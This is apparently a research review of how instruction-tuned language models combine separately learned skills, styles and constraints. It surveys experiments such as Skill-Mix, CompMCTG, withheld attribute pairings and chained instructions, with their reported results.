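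These results suggest that a model tuned on letters in pirate speech would usually explain the tides in plain English if nobody asked for pirate speech, though traces of the style might remain. This is useful because asking for pirate speech would make no difference if the model used it in every answer. But the experiment didn't test whether a model could apply a narrow style to new content on request, for example by writing a recipe as a poem.

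### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues then dispensed with training. They wrote a tiny language model by hand and multiplied its probabilities by those of Llama-2-7B. For each possible next token *w* after the text *x*:

*p*(*w* | *x*) = *p*_base(*w* | *x*) · *p*_rules(*w* | *x*) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Three rules give each token a score, and adding *s* to a token's score multiplies its probability by *e*^*s* before rescaling:

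- The score for ending the answer rises steadily, from 0 at the start to 15 after 250 tokens.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed adjustment. For example, "I" loses 5 points, because the base model often used it to begin a mistaken refusal, and the line break gains 1.
- Every token that has already appeared loses 1.5 points, which cuts its probability to about 22% of what it was.

The combined model won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the best narrow-task version of Llama. Without the first rule it won 10.4%, without the second 16.3% and without the third 14.3%. None of the rules depends on what the user asked, so the relevance of the answers must come from the base model. The quality of the answers was modest. Hewitt and colleagues considered only one of the three sample answers they printed really good.

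Some developers now mix instruction data into pretraining, which would make all of these results less surprising. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama-2, so they also tested OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included instruction-tuning data in its pretraining. OLMo gave similar results in the two training experiments, but they tried the hand-written rules only on Llama-2.

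### Training on stripped or misleading instructions

An earlier experiment suggested that tuned models may hardly use their instructions. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) used the 770-million-parameter T5 model and the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks. They cut the definition of each classification task down to a list of permitted labels and deleted the definitions of tasks that required written text. Models trained and tested on these stripped prompts did almost as well on new tasks as models that had the full definitions.

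In a second experiment, the model was trained on prompts whose worked example had the right format but the wrong answer. With up to 50 training items per task, the wrong answers made almost no difference to performance on new tasks. With 200, training on correct examples worked slightly better.

Much of the model's apparent skill on new classification tasks came from learning the answer format. Training on one item per task raised the share of answers that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%. Accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%, roughly the same as guessing at random among the permitted labels (42.6%). With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%.

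These findings don't show that language models in general ignore instructions. The stripped prompts still contained two correct worked examples, from which a model could often infer the task. Kung and Peng also tested a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on Alpaca's varied instructions. Removing the definitions lowered its overlap with reference answers on writing tasks from 44.4 to 34.8, so the model was using them. Their study now serves mainly as a warning that a model can gain 30 points in an evaluation by learning what an answer looks like.

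### Evidence for and against the superficial view

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* still described the superficial view as dominant in April 2026. The main evidence against it comes from tasks that require reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) separated style from correctness and found that improvements in style and formatting levelled off after about 100 examples. Performance on maths and multi-step questions kept rising with the number of examples, roughly following a power law. Tuned models could also learn and use facts from after pretraining ended.

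*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part by changing only a base model's last layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token. This made the model safer and less toxic, but it still did worse than the fully tuned model on school maths and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

The most thorough defence is by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They asked how much information must be added to a base model to reach a given score. For a task *T*, a target score *δ* and model weights *θ*, they define:

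*C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least *δ* on *T* when it has access to *θ*

The program can contain compressed training examples, adapter weights or a prompt. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the measurements are upper limits. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, was enough to bring the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on school maths. The three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help.

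Instruction following required a much longer program. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, to reach its best IFEval score of 68.5%. That is far smaller than the terabytes of pretraining text, but almost as large as the biggest tuning dataset in the study. A network with no pretraining reached 26.6% after tuning, presumably because some constraints, such as avoiding commas, can be met without a sensible answer. For the version of Olmo 3 that its developers had already fully tuned, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little further difference. That version's tuning data included training material for IFEval, which may partly explain this.

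Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to both criticisms. They argue that continued improvement doesn't refute the hypothesis, because reaching a high score may take little information even if the last few points take a great deal. They also argue that failure on maths after changing only the last layer doesn't prove the pretrained model lacked the knowledge, because this is an inefficient way to adapt a model. Both points are fair, but the reply sets no limit on how long a program can be before the adaptation stops being superficial, so the dispute remains one of degree.

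The two sides disagree least about style. If a model can learn a register from about a hundred examples and already has the facts from pretraining, it should need little extra training for a separable combination, such as explaining tides in pirate speech. Fine-tuning seems to add more to reasoning, which matters most for chained combinations. None of these studies measured whether content and register were both right in the same answer.

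### How many things a tuning prompt asks for

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, give a rough idea of how often tuning prompts combine intentions. They had ChatGPT tag the intentions in prompts from public datasets, then merged tags that meant the same thing. In the four datasets with the most tags per prompt, 306,044 samples averaged 4.48 tags each, from a set of 6,398 distinct tags.

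A typical prompt doesn't necessarily contain four or five instructions, because tags also cover subject matter, such as mathematics or a programming language, and some samples are whole conversations. *From Macro to Micro* (2025), which reused the tagging method, gives "Spelling and Grammar Check" and "Cosplay" as examples of tags. Both are counted the same way, although the first is a task and the second is closer to a register. The choice of datasets also raises the average, while removing rare tags lowers it.

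Even so, given the count, a model tuned on such data is unlikely to have seen only one request at a time. If every sample had 4.48 tags, the data would contain about 2.4 million pairs, including repeats. At most about 12% of the 20.5 million possible pairs would therefore occur, and less than 0.01% of the possible triples would. Pairs that people often ask for are much more likely to occur.

### Whether the combinations were in pretraining

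Searching the pretraining text is the obvious way to check whether it contained a combination. This is possible for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers released their training data. Finding one explanation of the tides in pirate speech would show that the text contained that combination. Finding none would be less conclusive, because a keyword search can miss a passage without the expected words.

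Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, estimated instead how many combinations a corpus could contain. Their test asks a model for a short text on a given topic that uses *k* randomly chosen skills, such as metaphor or a red herring. Let *p*ₛ be the average share of sentences that use a given skill, *p*ₜ the average share on a given topic and *L* the number of sentences in the corpus. If skills and topics occur independently, the average number of passages for each combination is at most:

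*p*ₛ^*k* · *p*ₜ · *L*

From RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text, they estimated upper limits of 0.0144 for *p*ₛ, 0.0022 for *p*ₜ and 50 billion for *L*. For five skills, the result is about 0.07 passages per combination, so the corpus can contain at most 7% of the combinations. GPT-4 succeeded on 12% under the strictest scoring, which left out common skills and gave no credit for naming a skill in the text. At least 40% of its successes must therefore have been new combinations. The same calculation for other set sizes gives:

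| Skills | Passages per combination, at most | GPT-4's success rate | Successes that must be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23,000 | 95% | no guarantee |
| 3 | 330 | 66% | no guarantee |
| 4 | 4.7 | 48% | no guarantee |
| 5 | 0.07 | 12% | over 40% |
| 6 | 0.001 | 8% | over 98% |

The argument assumes that skills occur independently of one another, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. Writers who use one rhetorical device may well use several, in which case the corpus would contain more of the larger sets of skills than the formula predicts. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so RedPajama is only a stand-in. If the real corpus were ten times larger, the guarantee for five skills would no longer hold, but at least 87% of the successes with six skills would still be new.

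Even if a set of five skills is new, it contains ten pairs, and the corpus could contain thousands of passages with each pair on the same topic. GPT-4 may therefore have extended combinations it had already seen rather than joined five skills for the first time. The formula allows more than a million passages for each combination of one topic and one register, so counting cannot show that the tides prompt is new. An alternative is to withhold some skills from fine-tuning altogether, as in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024).

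## Fine-tuning experiments that withhold particular pairings

Researchers can easily leave a combination of instructions out of the tuning data, though removing it from pretraining text is difficult. Several studies have withheld combinations in this way, but most used models that are small and old by current standards, and tasks such as headlines and product reviews.

### Tasks learned one after another

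In *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022) started from T0, a model already tuned on 50 datasets, and taught it eight more tasks in sequence. To prevent forgetting, they mixed 1% of the data from earlier tasks into the training for each new one. The new tasks included writing headlines that contained a required word, haiku, tweets in the style of a famous account, and replies to a speaker whose emotion was given in the prompt. They called the result CT0 and built versions with 3 and 11 billion parameters.

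The researchers then tested three kinds of request that training had not included. The closest to training was a request for a headline containing two or three required words, where training had required only one. CT0 included a single required word 77% of the time and all three words 40% of the time. For two words, the paper's text gives 50% and its table gives 56.4%, without explaining the difference. If each word had an independent 77% chance of appearing, the rates would be 59% for two words and 46% for three, somewhat above the reported figures. When the prompt didn't ask for the two words, both still appeared 15.4% of the time.

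Tweets were a better test because they combined instructions from different tasks. In training, only headline prompts required a particular word, and only tweet prompts specified an author's style. When asked for a tweet on a given topic, in an author's style and containing a given word, CT0 included the word 46.4% of the time, compared with 10.7% when the prompt didn't require it. The constraint therefore carried over to a new task, but less reliably than in headlines. The 46.4% appears to include tweets that had the required word but the wrong style, so the share that met every requirement may be lower.

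The third request was for a haiku with a particular emotion, although only the dialogue task had mentioned emotions. A sentiment classifier's output for the poems changed with the emotion in the prompt. Scialom and colleagues did not report whether these poems were still proper haiku. One printed example, with the topic "held my hand" and the emotion "faithful", has the right 17 syllables, but in phrases of 8, 5 and 4 instead of the traditional 5, 7 and 5.

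They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model from random weights, which never learned the tasks. It put the required word in 0.1% of headlines, while a pretrained model with the same architecture did so in 89.4%. Learning the tasks therefore depended on pretraining. The comparison does not directly test how models combine tasks, because they gave the randomly initialized model no combined requests, and it could not do the tasks separately.

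### A topic never paired with a length

Zhang, Glass and He (2022), in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, withheld pairings more systematically. They wrote a grammar that generates varied commands, such as "Please generate an AG news report with a sports topic." Their two datasets were news reports with four topics and three length ranges, and Yelp reviews with five sentiment levels and five length ranges.

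For one topic at a time, they removed every mention of length from the training commands. The model might see requests for short business reports and long world news, but requests for sports reports never specified a length. At test time, it had to write a sports report of a given length. They repeated this for each topic and each level of sentiment, and averaged the results. A text counted as correct only if it met both requirements, so the scores measure joint success:

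| Dataset | Model | Pairing in training | Pairing withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Fine-tuned on commands | 61.2% | 59.3% |
| News | Guided by a classifier | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Reviews | Fine-tuned on commands | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| Reviews | Guided by a classifier | 64.0% | 4.6% |

The fine-tuned model performed almost as well when pairings were withheld from training. The classifier-guided model did better than the fine-tuned one when training included every pairing, but it did badly when some were withheld. On reviews, its score fell close to the 4% expected from choosing at random among the 25 combinations. Its writing also deteriorated. On news, its perplexity (a measure of how hard a text is for another language model to predict) rose from about 12 to 57.

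The classifier-guided model works by adjusting the probability of each possible next token *w* after the text *x*, given a command *c*:

*p*(*w* | *x*, *c*) ∝ *p*_LM(*w* | *x*) · *p*(match | *x* followed by *w*, *c*)

The second factor is a classifier's estimate of whether the text so far fits the command. The method resembles the product formula, except that a single factor covers the whole command. The classifier had never judged a command that joined sports and length, so there was little reason to expect it to judge one well. An older version of the method is much closer to the formula because it trains a separate classifier for each attribute and multiplies their outputs. Zhang and colleagues tested that version only with complete training data, so their results are not evidence against multiplying the effects of separate instructions.

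The fine-tuned model handled new pairings much better than other kinds of novelty. Unfamiliar, hand-written wording reduced its joint success to 50.5% on news and 25.0% on reviews. When Zhang and colleagues withheld a news topic altogether, only 22.2% of the texts meant to be about that topic were about it, compared with 96.7% for topics in the training data.

This was a fairly mild way to withhold a pairing, though. Sports reports of every length stayed in the training data, and their commands just didn't specify length, so the model could still learn what short and long sports reports look like. The experiment also used GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters.

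### From one withheld combination to minimal coverage

Withholding a single combination leaves many related examples in training. To find out what happens as coverage shrinks, Zhong and colleagues built CompMCTG, a benchmark of four review datasets with 8 to 40 combinations of attributes each. It has three ways of splitting them:

- Hold-Out withholds one combination and trains on all the others. The experimenters repeat this for every combination and average the results.
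- ACD, short for attribute compound divergence, withholds half of the combinations. It chooses them so that pairs of attributes that are common in training are rare in the test, and the other way round.
- Few-Shot trains on the smallest number of combinations that still includes every attribute.

For ACD, let *p*ᵢ be the share of attribute pair *i* among all pairs in the trained half, and *q*ᵢ its share in the withheld half. The divergence between the halves is:

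*D* = 1 − Σᵢ *p*ᵢ^*α* *q*ᵢ^(1−*α*)

Here *α* is a setting between 0 and 1. *D* is 0 if both halves contain the same pairs in the same proportions, and 1 if they share no pairs. A search procedure looks for splits with a high *D*.

Withholding combinations at random can make a model seem better at new combinations than it is. On a dataset of restaurant reviews with four attributes per text, two methods showed almost no loss when the experimenters withheld a random half of the combinations. With the ACD split, one lost 5.7% of its accuracy and the other 2.0%. The random split was probably easier because a new set of four attributes can consist entirely of familiar pairs.

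Zhong and colleagues compared two families of methods. Joint methods train one system on texts labelled with all their attributes. CTRL, for example, places a code for each attribute before the text and fine-tunes the whole model. Separate methods learn each attribute on its own and combine them when generating. The table gives accuracy in per cent on trained combinations, followed by accuracy on withheld ones:

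| Method | Type | Hold-Out | ACD | Few-Shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | joint | 78.9 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 70.0 | 77.9 → 65.9 |
| Contrastive Prefix | joint | 83.8 → 80.4 | 81.2 → 69.8 | 79.9 → 57.6 |
| DCG | joint | 79.7 → 76.7 | 78.4 → 67.7 | 78.9 → 59.3 |
| Dis-Lens | separate | 84.8 → 55.6 | 85.5 → 49.5 | 87.8 → 51.5 |
| Prior | separate | 73.6 → 49.9 | 78.2 → 50.1 | 85.2 → 51.7 |

The joint methods lost only three or four points with one combination withheld, but 12 to 22 points with minimal coverage. Dis-Lens, the better of the separate methods on trained combinations, lost 29 points with just one combination withheld. The last two columns overlap because ACD and Few-Shot produce the same splits for the two datasets with two attributes per text.

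*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that coverage also mattered for image generators. With the total amount of data fixed, training on more distinct combinations raised accuracy on withheld combinations, but training on more examples of each combination did not.

Few-Shot trains on few combinations and can also leave some of them unconnected to the rest. In one split, the training data has negative reviews of films, hotels and tablets, and positive reviews only of cars. The car reviews share neither topic nor sentiment with the others, so this split lacks the connected support that Redhardt and colleagues found necessary in their artificial tasks. When each text has two attributes, covering every value with as few combinations as possible always leaves such a gap. The gap may therefore account for some of the extra loss. CTRL still averaged 67.7% on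 this dataset, perhaps because its base model had already learned in pretraining how people praise films.

### What the averages leave out

These accuracies are averages over attributes, so they measure success on each instruction separately. When CTRL wrote Amazon product reviews after Few-Shot training, 76.5% of its texts for withheld combinations had the right sentiment and 67.9% had the right topic. These figures add up to about 144%, so at least 44% of the texts must have had both. CTRL could therefore write many reviews with combinations absent from its tuning data.

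The averages are less informative for the Yelp dataset, where each text has one of two sentiments, one of two grammatical persons and one of two tenses. Two training combinations, such as "positive, singular, past" and "negative, plural, present", are enough to include every attribute. For any other combination, a model that copied the closer of these two would get two of the three attributes right, an average of 67%, but never all three. CTRL averaged 64% on this dataset, so its average is not evidence that it could combine attributes in new ways.

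Human raters scored how well each text matched the whole combination, on a scale from 1 to 5, and found a similar difference between the methods. When one combination was withheld, CTRL's score barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.75, while Dis-Lens's fell from 4.10 to 2.55. The raters saw only ten texts for each condition in each dataset, but the drop for Dis-Lens is large. The human ratings are also useful because some of the automatic classifiers were inaccurate. The one for the author's gender was right only 71% of the time on real reviews.

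Zhong and colleagues also tested Llama 2 and ChatGPT with five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. When one combination was withheld, Llama 2 fell from 62.6% to 40.8% and ChatGPT from 56.6% to 49.2%. But the prompts described attributes with codes such as "cuisine-0", which the models had to decipher from the examples. For trained combinations, all five examples had the requested attributes, while for withheld ones the examples were a random sample of the training data. The models may therefore have done worse only because they could not work out the codes, a problem that instructions in plain English would avoid.

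### Why joint training works better

Dis-Lens represents each text as a point in an internal space and learns a region for each attribute. To write a positive film review, it searches for a point where the "positive" and "film" regions overlap. These overlaps come from training texts that have both attributes, so they match the combinations in the training data. In the split where the only positive reviews were of cars, Zhong and colleagues found four overlaps, one for each trained combination, and practically none for positive reviews of films, hotels or tablets, which left the method with nowhere to search for those combinations.

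In CTRL, the codes for "positive" and "film" enter the same network together, and the network can use both even if they were never paired in training. When only one combination is withheld, the network has also been trained on each code paired with others.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that joint methods fail for a different reason: they represent a new combination as if it were a similar one from training. A model that has seen positive sentences about sport only in the past tense may ignore a request for the present tense and write "The book sparked my love for sports." They tried to prevent this by practising recombination during training. Their method takes an ordinary batch of examples *B*₁ and a second batch *B*₂ whose combinations recombine the attributes in *B*₁. It then minimises:

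*L*(*θ*; *B*₁) + *λ* · *L*(*θ*′; *B*₂), where *θ*′ = *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*; *B*₁)

Here *L* is the training loss, *θ* the trainable weights, *η* the size of a training step and *λ* the importance of the second term. *θ*′ are the weights the model would have after one step on *B*₁, so the second term favours steps that also help with combinations missing from the first batch. Training this way improved accuracy on withheld combinations in 17 of 18 comparisons, but by 3.6 points at most and often by less than one. It cannot help with Few-Shot splits, which contain no recombinations to train on.

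The type of training signal may matter more. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared training by imitation with training that rewards a correct final output, using several benchmarks of compositional generalisation. Models trained by imitation overfitted to combinations that were frequent in the training data. Models trained with rewards did better on unseen combinations, particularly more complex ones. CTRL and the other methods in CompMCTG all learned by imitation, so their performance may drop more on unseen combinations than that of an assistant trained with rewards.

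A model tuned on factual questions and pirate letters might still combine the two, even though Dis-Lens failed, because a single network learns both instructions, as in CTRL. But CTRL has an advantage over such a model, since each of its training texts comes with several codes, while the model in the pirate example is trained on one instruction at a time.

*Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) is closer to the pirate example in this respect. Its models learned single tasks with written reasoning and then had to combine three tasks without any combined examples. One model trained on all the single tasks solved 82.3% of the combined string problems, while merging models trained on one task each gave only 61.3%. When asked to write a text that used three skills, the jointly trained model met every requirement 28.2% of the time and the merged one 13.1%. A reasoning format designed to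 make the tasks easier to combine raised the jointly trained model's scores to 86.7% and 33.1%. A single network can therefore combine skills it learned separately, though success varied greatly with the task. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) reports mixed results from combining adapters for sentiment and topic.

### Instructions that always came with another behaviour

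A more recent experiment withheld combinations of full English instructions from a larger model. In *Tell Me What To Learn*, Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026) built a system on Llama 3 8B. The system reads a document together with an instruction about what to learn from it, then stores the result in a separate memory that it uses to answer later questions. The documents contain deliberately false statements, such as "Angola is located in Antarctica", so that a model can't give the expected answer from pretraining alone.

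Training used three kinds of instruction:

- Learn only the facts in one category, such as countries.
- Learn only the document's format.
- Learn everything in the document, but refuse to answer questions about one category.

The test joined parts of the first and third. For example, the model might have to learn only the facts about countries, refuse questions about facts concerning sports, and ignore everything else. The 12 categories used in training give 144 such pairings, and Bennett and colleagues wrote instructions for 48 of them, chosen at random. They compared the memory system with a version of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on the same data and that kept the document and instruction in its prompt:

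| Measure | Memory system | Fine-tuned Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested facts that it learned | 100% | 100% |
| Other facts that it ignored | 51.1% | 4.0% |
| Forbidden questions that it refused | 75.2% | 84.3% |
| Refusals that were correct | 90.4% | 82% |

Both models learned the requested facts and refused most of the forbidden questions, so they followed much of the new instruction. Their main failure was learning facts they should have ignored, and fine-tuned Llama 3 learned nearly all of those.

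In the training data, every instruction to refuse also told the model to learn the rest of the document, which likely explains the result. The models may have treated the two as a single behaviour, and then done both when the new instruction asked only for refusal. Lippl and Stachenfeld's shortcut bias arises from the same sort of correlation.

A separate test with ordinary instructions to learn one category supports this explanation. Fine-tuned Llama 3 ignored 51.5% of the facts it was supposed to ignore, and the memory system ignored 77.4%. Both models did much better than with the combined instructions, even though this test was harder in other ways, because it used categories that the training instructions had never targeted and presented ten documents in a row. A more direct check would be to add a few training examples that pair refusal with learning only one category and see whether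 the models then ignore the other facts.

The test is also easier than the tides prompt in one respect, because the model never has to follow both instructions in the same answer. Learning facts about countries and refusing questions about sports affect answers to different questions.

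## Experiments comparing single-skill training with combined-skill training

A developer who wants a model to explain the tides in pirate speech can tune it on factual questions and pirate letters and hope that it combines them. The developer can also add examples of other combinations, such as recipes in verse, but no factual answers in pirate speech. Several groups of researchers have compared these approaches by training one copy of a model on single skills and another on data that includes some combinations, then testing both on combinations that neither has seen.

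### Pairs and triples of language skills

The most informative comparison uses Skill-Mix, a test from Yu and colleagues that asks a model for a short text on a given topic that demonstrates *k* randomly chosen skills. The text can have at most *k* − 1 sentences (or one sentence if *k* is 1), so at least one sentence must demonstrate more than one skill. A grader model awards one point for each skill demonstrated, and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. Full marks require all *k* + 3 points, so the share of texts with full marks measures how often a model meets all the requirements at once.

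In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tuned two small chat models on answers to this test. They divided its 101 skills by category. The 53 literary and rhetorical skills became training skills, and the other 48, which include logic, common sense and reasoning about other people's beliefs, became held-out skills. GPT-4 wrote the training texts, and the researchers kept only those with full marks:

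- 4,077 texts with one skill, taken from all 101 skills;
- 6,277 texts with two training skills;
- 3,603 texts with three training skills.

According to the paper's abstract, the models saw only training skills during fine-tuning, but a footnote explains that the single-skill texts also covered the held-out skills. The models therefore practised each held-out skill alone and never with another skill, so every set of held-out skills was an unseen combination. The test topics were new too. The table shows how often each model got full marks on held-out skills, in per cent:

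| Model | Training data | One skill | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | no extra training | 46 | 28 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| | single skills | 87 | 43 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| | single skills and pairs | 95 | 75 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| | single skills, pairs and triples | 96 | 78 | 37 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | no extra training | 85 | 48 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| | single skills | 97 | 64 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
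| | single skills and pairs | 97 | 85 | 37 | 17 | 10 |
| | single skills, pairs and triples | 97 | 86 | 49 | 26 | 13 |

Single-skill training clearly taught Llama the skills and helped somewhat with pairs, but success with three skills rose only from 4% to 5%. Adding training texts that combined two or three other skills raised it to 37%. Adding only pairs raised it to 25%, even though no training text then had more than two skills. These rates are generous, because a combination counted as a success if any of three attempts got full marks.

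Training on the combined examples also raised Llama's single-skill success rate, from 87% to 96%, but this explains little of the difference. If skills failed independently, those rates would give three-skill success rates of about 66% without the combined examples and 88% with them. The actual rates were 5% and 37%, so the model's main difficulty was using the skills together.

The results for literary and rhetorical skills were starker. Single-skill training raised Llama's success with one of these skills from 52% to 87%, but its success with two fell from 17% to 15%. Adding two-skill texts to the training data raised two-skill success to 50%. This is weak evidence about unseen combinations, because 6,277 texts are enough to cover most of the 1,378 possible pairs several times. Triples are a better test, since the training texts could include at most 15% of them. Three-skill success was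 zero after single-skill training and 24% after training on all the data.

The amount of data does not explain the benefit of triples either. Zhao and colleagues compared Llama trained on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills against Llama trained on 8,000 texts that included some triples. On sets drawn from all 101 skills, the model trained on the smaller dataset scored 30% against 17% for three skills, and 11% against 1% for four.

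### What the combined examples teach

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining, which they could apply to skills they had never combined. Practice with one group of skills did help with another, which supports this conclusion, but the models may have learned something more modest, such as using every item listed in a prompt. All the prompts had the same layout, so the experiment cannot show whether the improvement would carry over to requests phrased differently. The researchers also describe the skills as "near relatives" and leave open how far the effect extends.

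A second measure suggests that the models probably learned more than the test's general requirements, such as the length limit. It gives the average share of requested skills that a text contained, counting any text that was off topic, incoherent or too long as zero. After single-skill training, Llama scored 54% on this measure for combinations of three held-out skills. Its texts therefore met all the general requirements for at least 54% of the combinations, but they got full marks for only 5%. Llama usually left out one or two skills.

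GPT-4's double role is another possible problem, because it wrote the training texts and also graded the results. A grader that favoured its own style would favour models that imitate it. To check, Zhao and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade Llama's texts for skills from the full set:

| Training data | Three skills, GPT-4 | Three skills, Claude | Four skills, GPT-4 | Four skills, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
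| No extra training | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Single skills | 5 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Single skills, pairs and triples | 33 | 57 | 15 | 26 |

Claude graded more leniently, but its scores showed the same pattern. GPT-4 also wrote the single-skill texts, so a preference for its style should have helped both tuned models. The comparison is also limited because the researchers could not afford to repeat the training with different random seeds, and because both models date from 2023.

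### Data quality as a rival explanation

*Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect and introduces a method called STEPS. The method arranges skills in a tree based on which ones occur together in existing instructions, with closely related skills on the same branch. It then selects sets of skills that are varied but not too far apart in the tree. For each set, GPT-4.1 receives an existing example of each skill and writes a new conversation that requires all the skills.

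The researchers tested the models on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, with GPT-4o grading the responses. Scores can be negative, and GPT-4o scores 59.3. A model tuned on 4,000 single-skill examples scored −22.75. Adding 500 two-skill examples raised the score to 23.91. Adding 500 six-skill examples instead raised it to 27.19, and a mixture of examples with one to six skills raised it to 31.52. The researchers take the improvement from adding two-skill examples as evidence that even a little exposure to combinations fundamentally changes how a model handles complex requests.

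But the starting score is suspiciously low. Untuned base models score about as badly, at −22.7 for Mistral-7B and −25.7 for Llama-3-8B. The model therefore seems to have learned almost nothing from the 4,000 single-skill examples, not even how to answer like an assistant, which a model learned very well from LIMA's 1,000 examples. Training on the Alpaca data, which also consists mostly of single instructions, raised the same two base models to −14.0 and −6.1. If the single-skill examples were weak, adding any good data would produce a large gain.

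The 500 new examples may have helped mainly because GPT-4.1 wrote them at length and in detail. Their quality was uneven, though. One printed example combines a geometry problem with database code. The code rounds the dimensions of a box and then checks its volume so strictly that the rounded values would fail. The model may have learned the length and polish of a modern assistant's answers, which GPT-4o would probably rate highly.

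The results for models that their developers had already tuned also point to data quality. Training on 4,000 STEPS examples raised these models' WildBench scores by only 0.3 points for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.4 for Mistral and 2.1 for Llama 3. If the combined examples had taught the models to combine skills, the gains would probably have been larger, unless the developers' own data had already taught this. A fair test would have GPT-4.1 write 500 single-skill examples of similar length. Zhao and colleagues had such a control because GPT-4 wrote both their single-skill and combined texts, which makes their smaller effect more convincing.

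The choice of combinations mattered. When Wei, Du and colleagues let the method combine skills from anywhere in the tree, the tuned Qwen model's score fell from 45.4 to 35.1 and the tuned Llama's from 34.2 to 29.3. They attribute this to incoherent combinations, so adding random mixtures of instructions to a good model's training can make it worse.

### Instructions in sequence

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Compositional Generalization of Large Language Models*, used instructions with one to four steps, such as "translate this paragraph and summarise the translation". They tuned separate LLaMA models on each number of steps and measured how much the answers overlapped with ChatGPT's. On three-step instructions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.5 after training on single instructions, 21.8 after training on two steps and 22.0 after training on three. On single instructions,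 the model trained on four steps scored 17.7, compared with 16.7 for the one trained on single instructions. These scores only roughly indicate whether a model completed each step, because all of them are low and an answer that differs from ChatGPT's can be just as good.

The difference was larger in *Chain-of-Instructions* (Hayati, Jung and colleagues, 2025), where each step takes the previous output as its input. A typical chain asks for a title, then for the title in the style of a blog, then for a French translation. The table shows overlap with reference answers for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

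| Training data | Two-step chains | Three-step chains | Hard single tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24.9 | 23.7 | 8.5 |
| Single instructions | 39.7 | 29.6 | 27.7 |
| Two-step chains only | 60.4 | 48.3 | 10.7 |
| Single instructions and two-step chains | 70.8 | 59.8 | 24.4 |
| Single instructions, two-step and three-step chains | 45.2 | 61.6 | 29.4 |

Training on two-step chains improved performance on three-step chains almost as much as training on three-step chains did. Part of the gain came from layout, because the reference answers label and print the output of every step, and only models tuned on chains had learned to do that. An answer that skips a step can also score well on overlap with the reference answer. One prompt asks for a paraphrase of a sentence and then a verdict on its punctuation. The model tuned on single instructions copied the sentence almost unchanged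 and gave no verdict, but still scored 75 out of 100.

Other evidence suggests that the improvement was still real. Human raters and a language model acting as judge both preferred the chain-tuned models' answers on both lengths of chain. However, the test chains were unreliable. Hayati and colleagues inspected samples and found that only 75% of the two-step chains and 59% of the three-step chains were valid.

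Combined examples may not be able to replace single ones. Mistral scored 10.7 on hard single tasks (last column of the table) after training only on two-step chains, compared with 27.7 after training on single instructions.

### Reinforcement learning on single operations and on sequences

The studies so far train by imitation, so a model may simply copy the form of the combined answers. He and colleagues avoided this by rewarding only the correct final result. Their tasks involve five ways of storing data, including arrays and search trees. In a single-operation task, the model might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting positions from zero, and return [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence task continues from there:

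1. Insert 4 at position 2: [1, 2, 4, 3].
2. Delete position 0: [2, 4, 3].
3. Insert 5 at position 1: [2, 5, 4, 3].

If the model misplaces the 4 in the first step, the final list will be wrong even if it carries out the other steps perfectly.

They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences, with the same number of training steps. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems went up to 30. The tasks had three levels of dependency:

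| Level | Structure | Example | Effect of single-operation training on sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One operation, repeated | A series of insertions | Slight improvement |
| II | Different operations in a row | Insertions mixed with deletions | Little or no improvement |
| III | Branches that later merge | A tree that summarises parts of a list | Little improvement, with accuracy soon near zero |

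Training on sequences improved accuracy on sequences at every level and was generally as effective for single operations as training on them directly. The same difference appeared at Level II with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At Level III, all versions of the model were nearly perfect on single operations, so the failures at that level did not come from a lack of basic skill. Even with sequence training, accuracy at Level III fell steeply on longer problems, and improvements were modest on tasks that required new skills.

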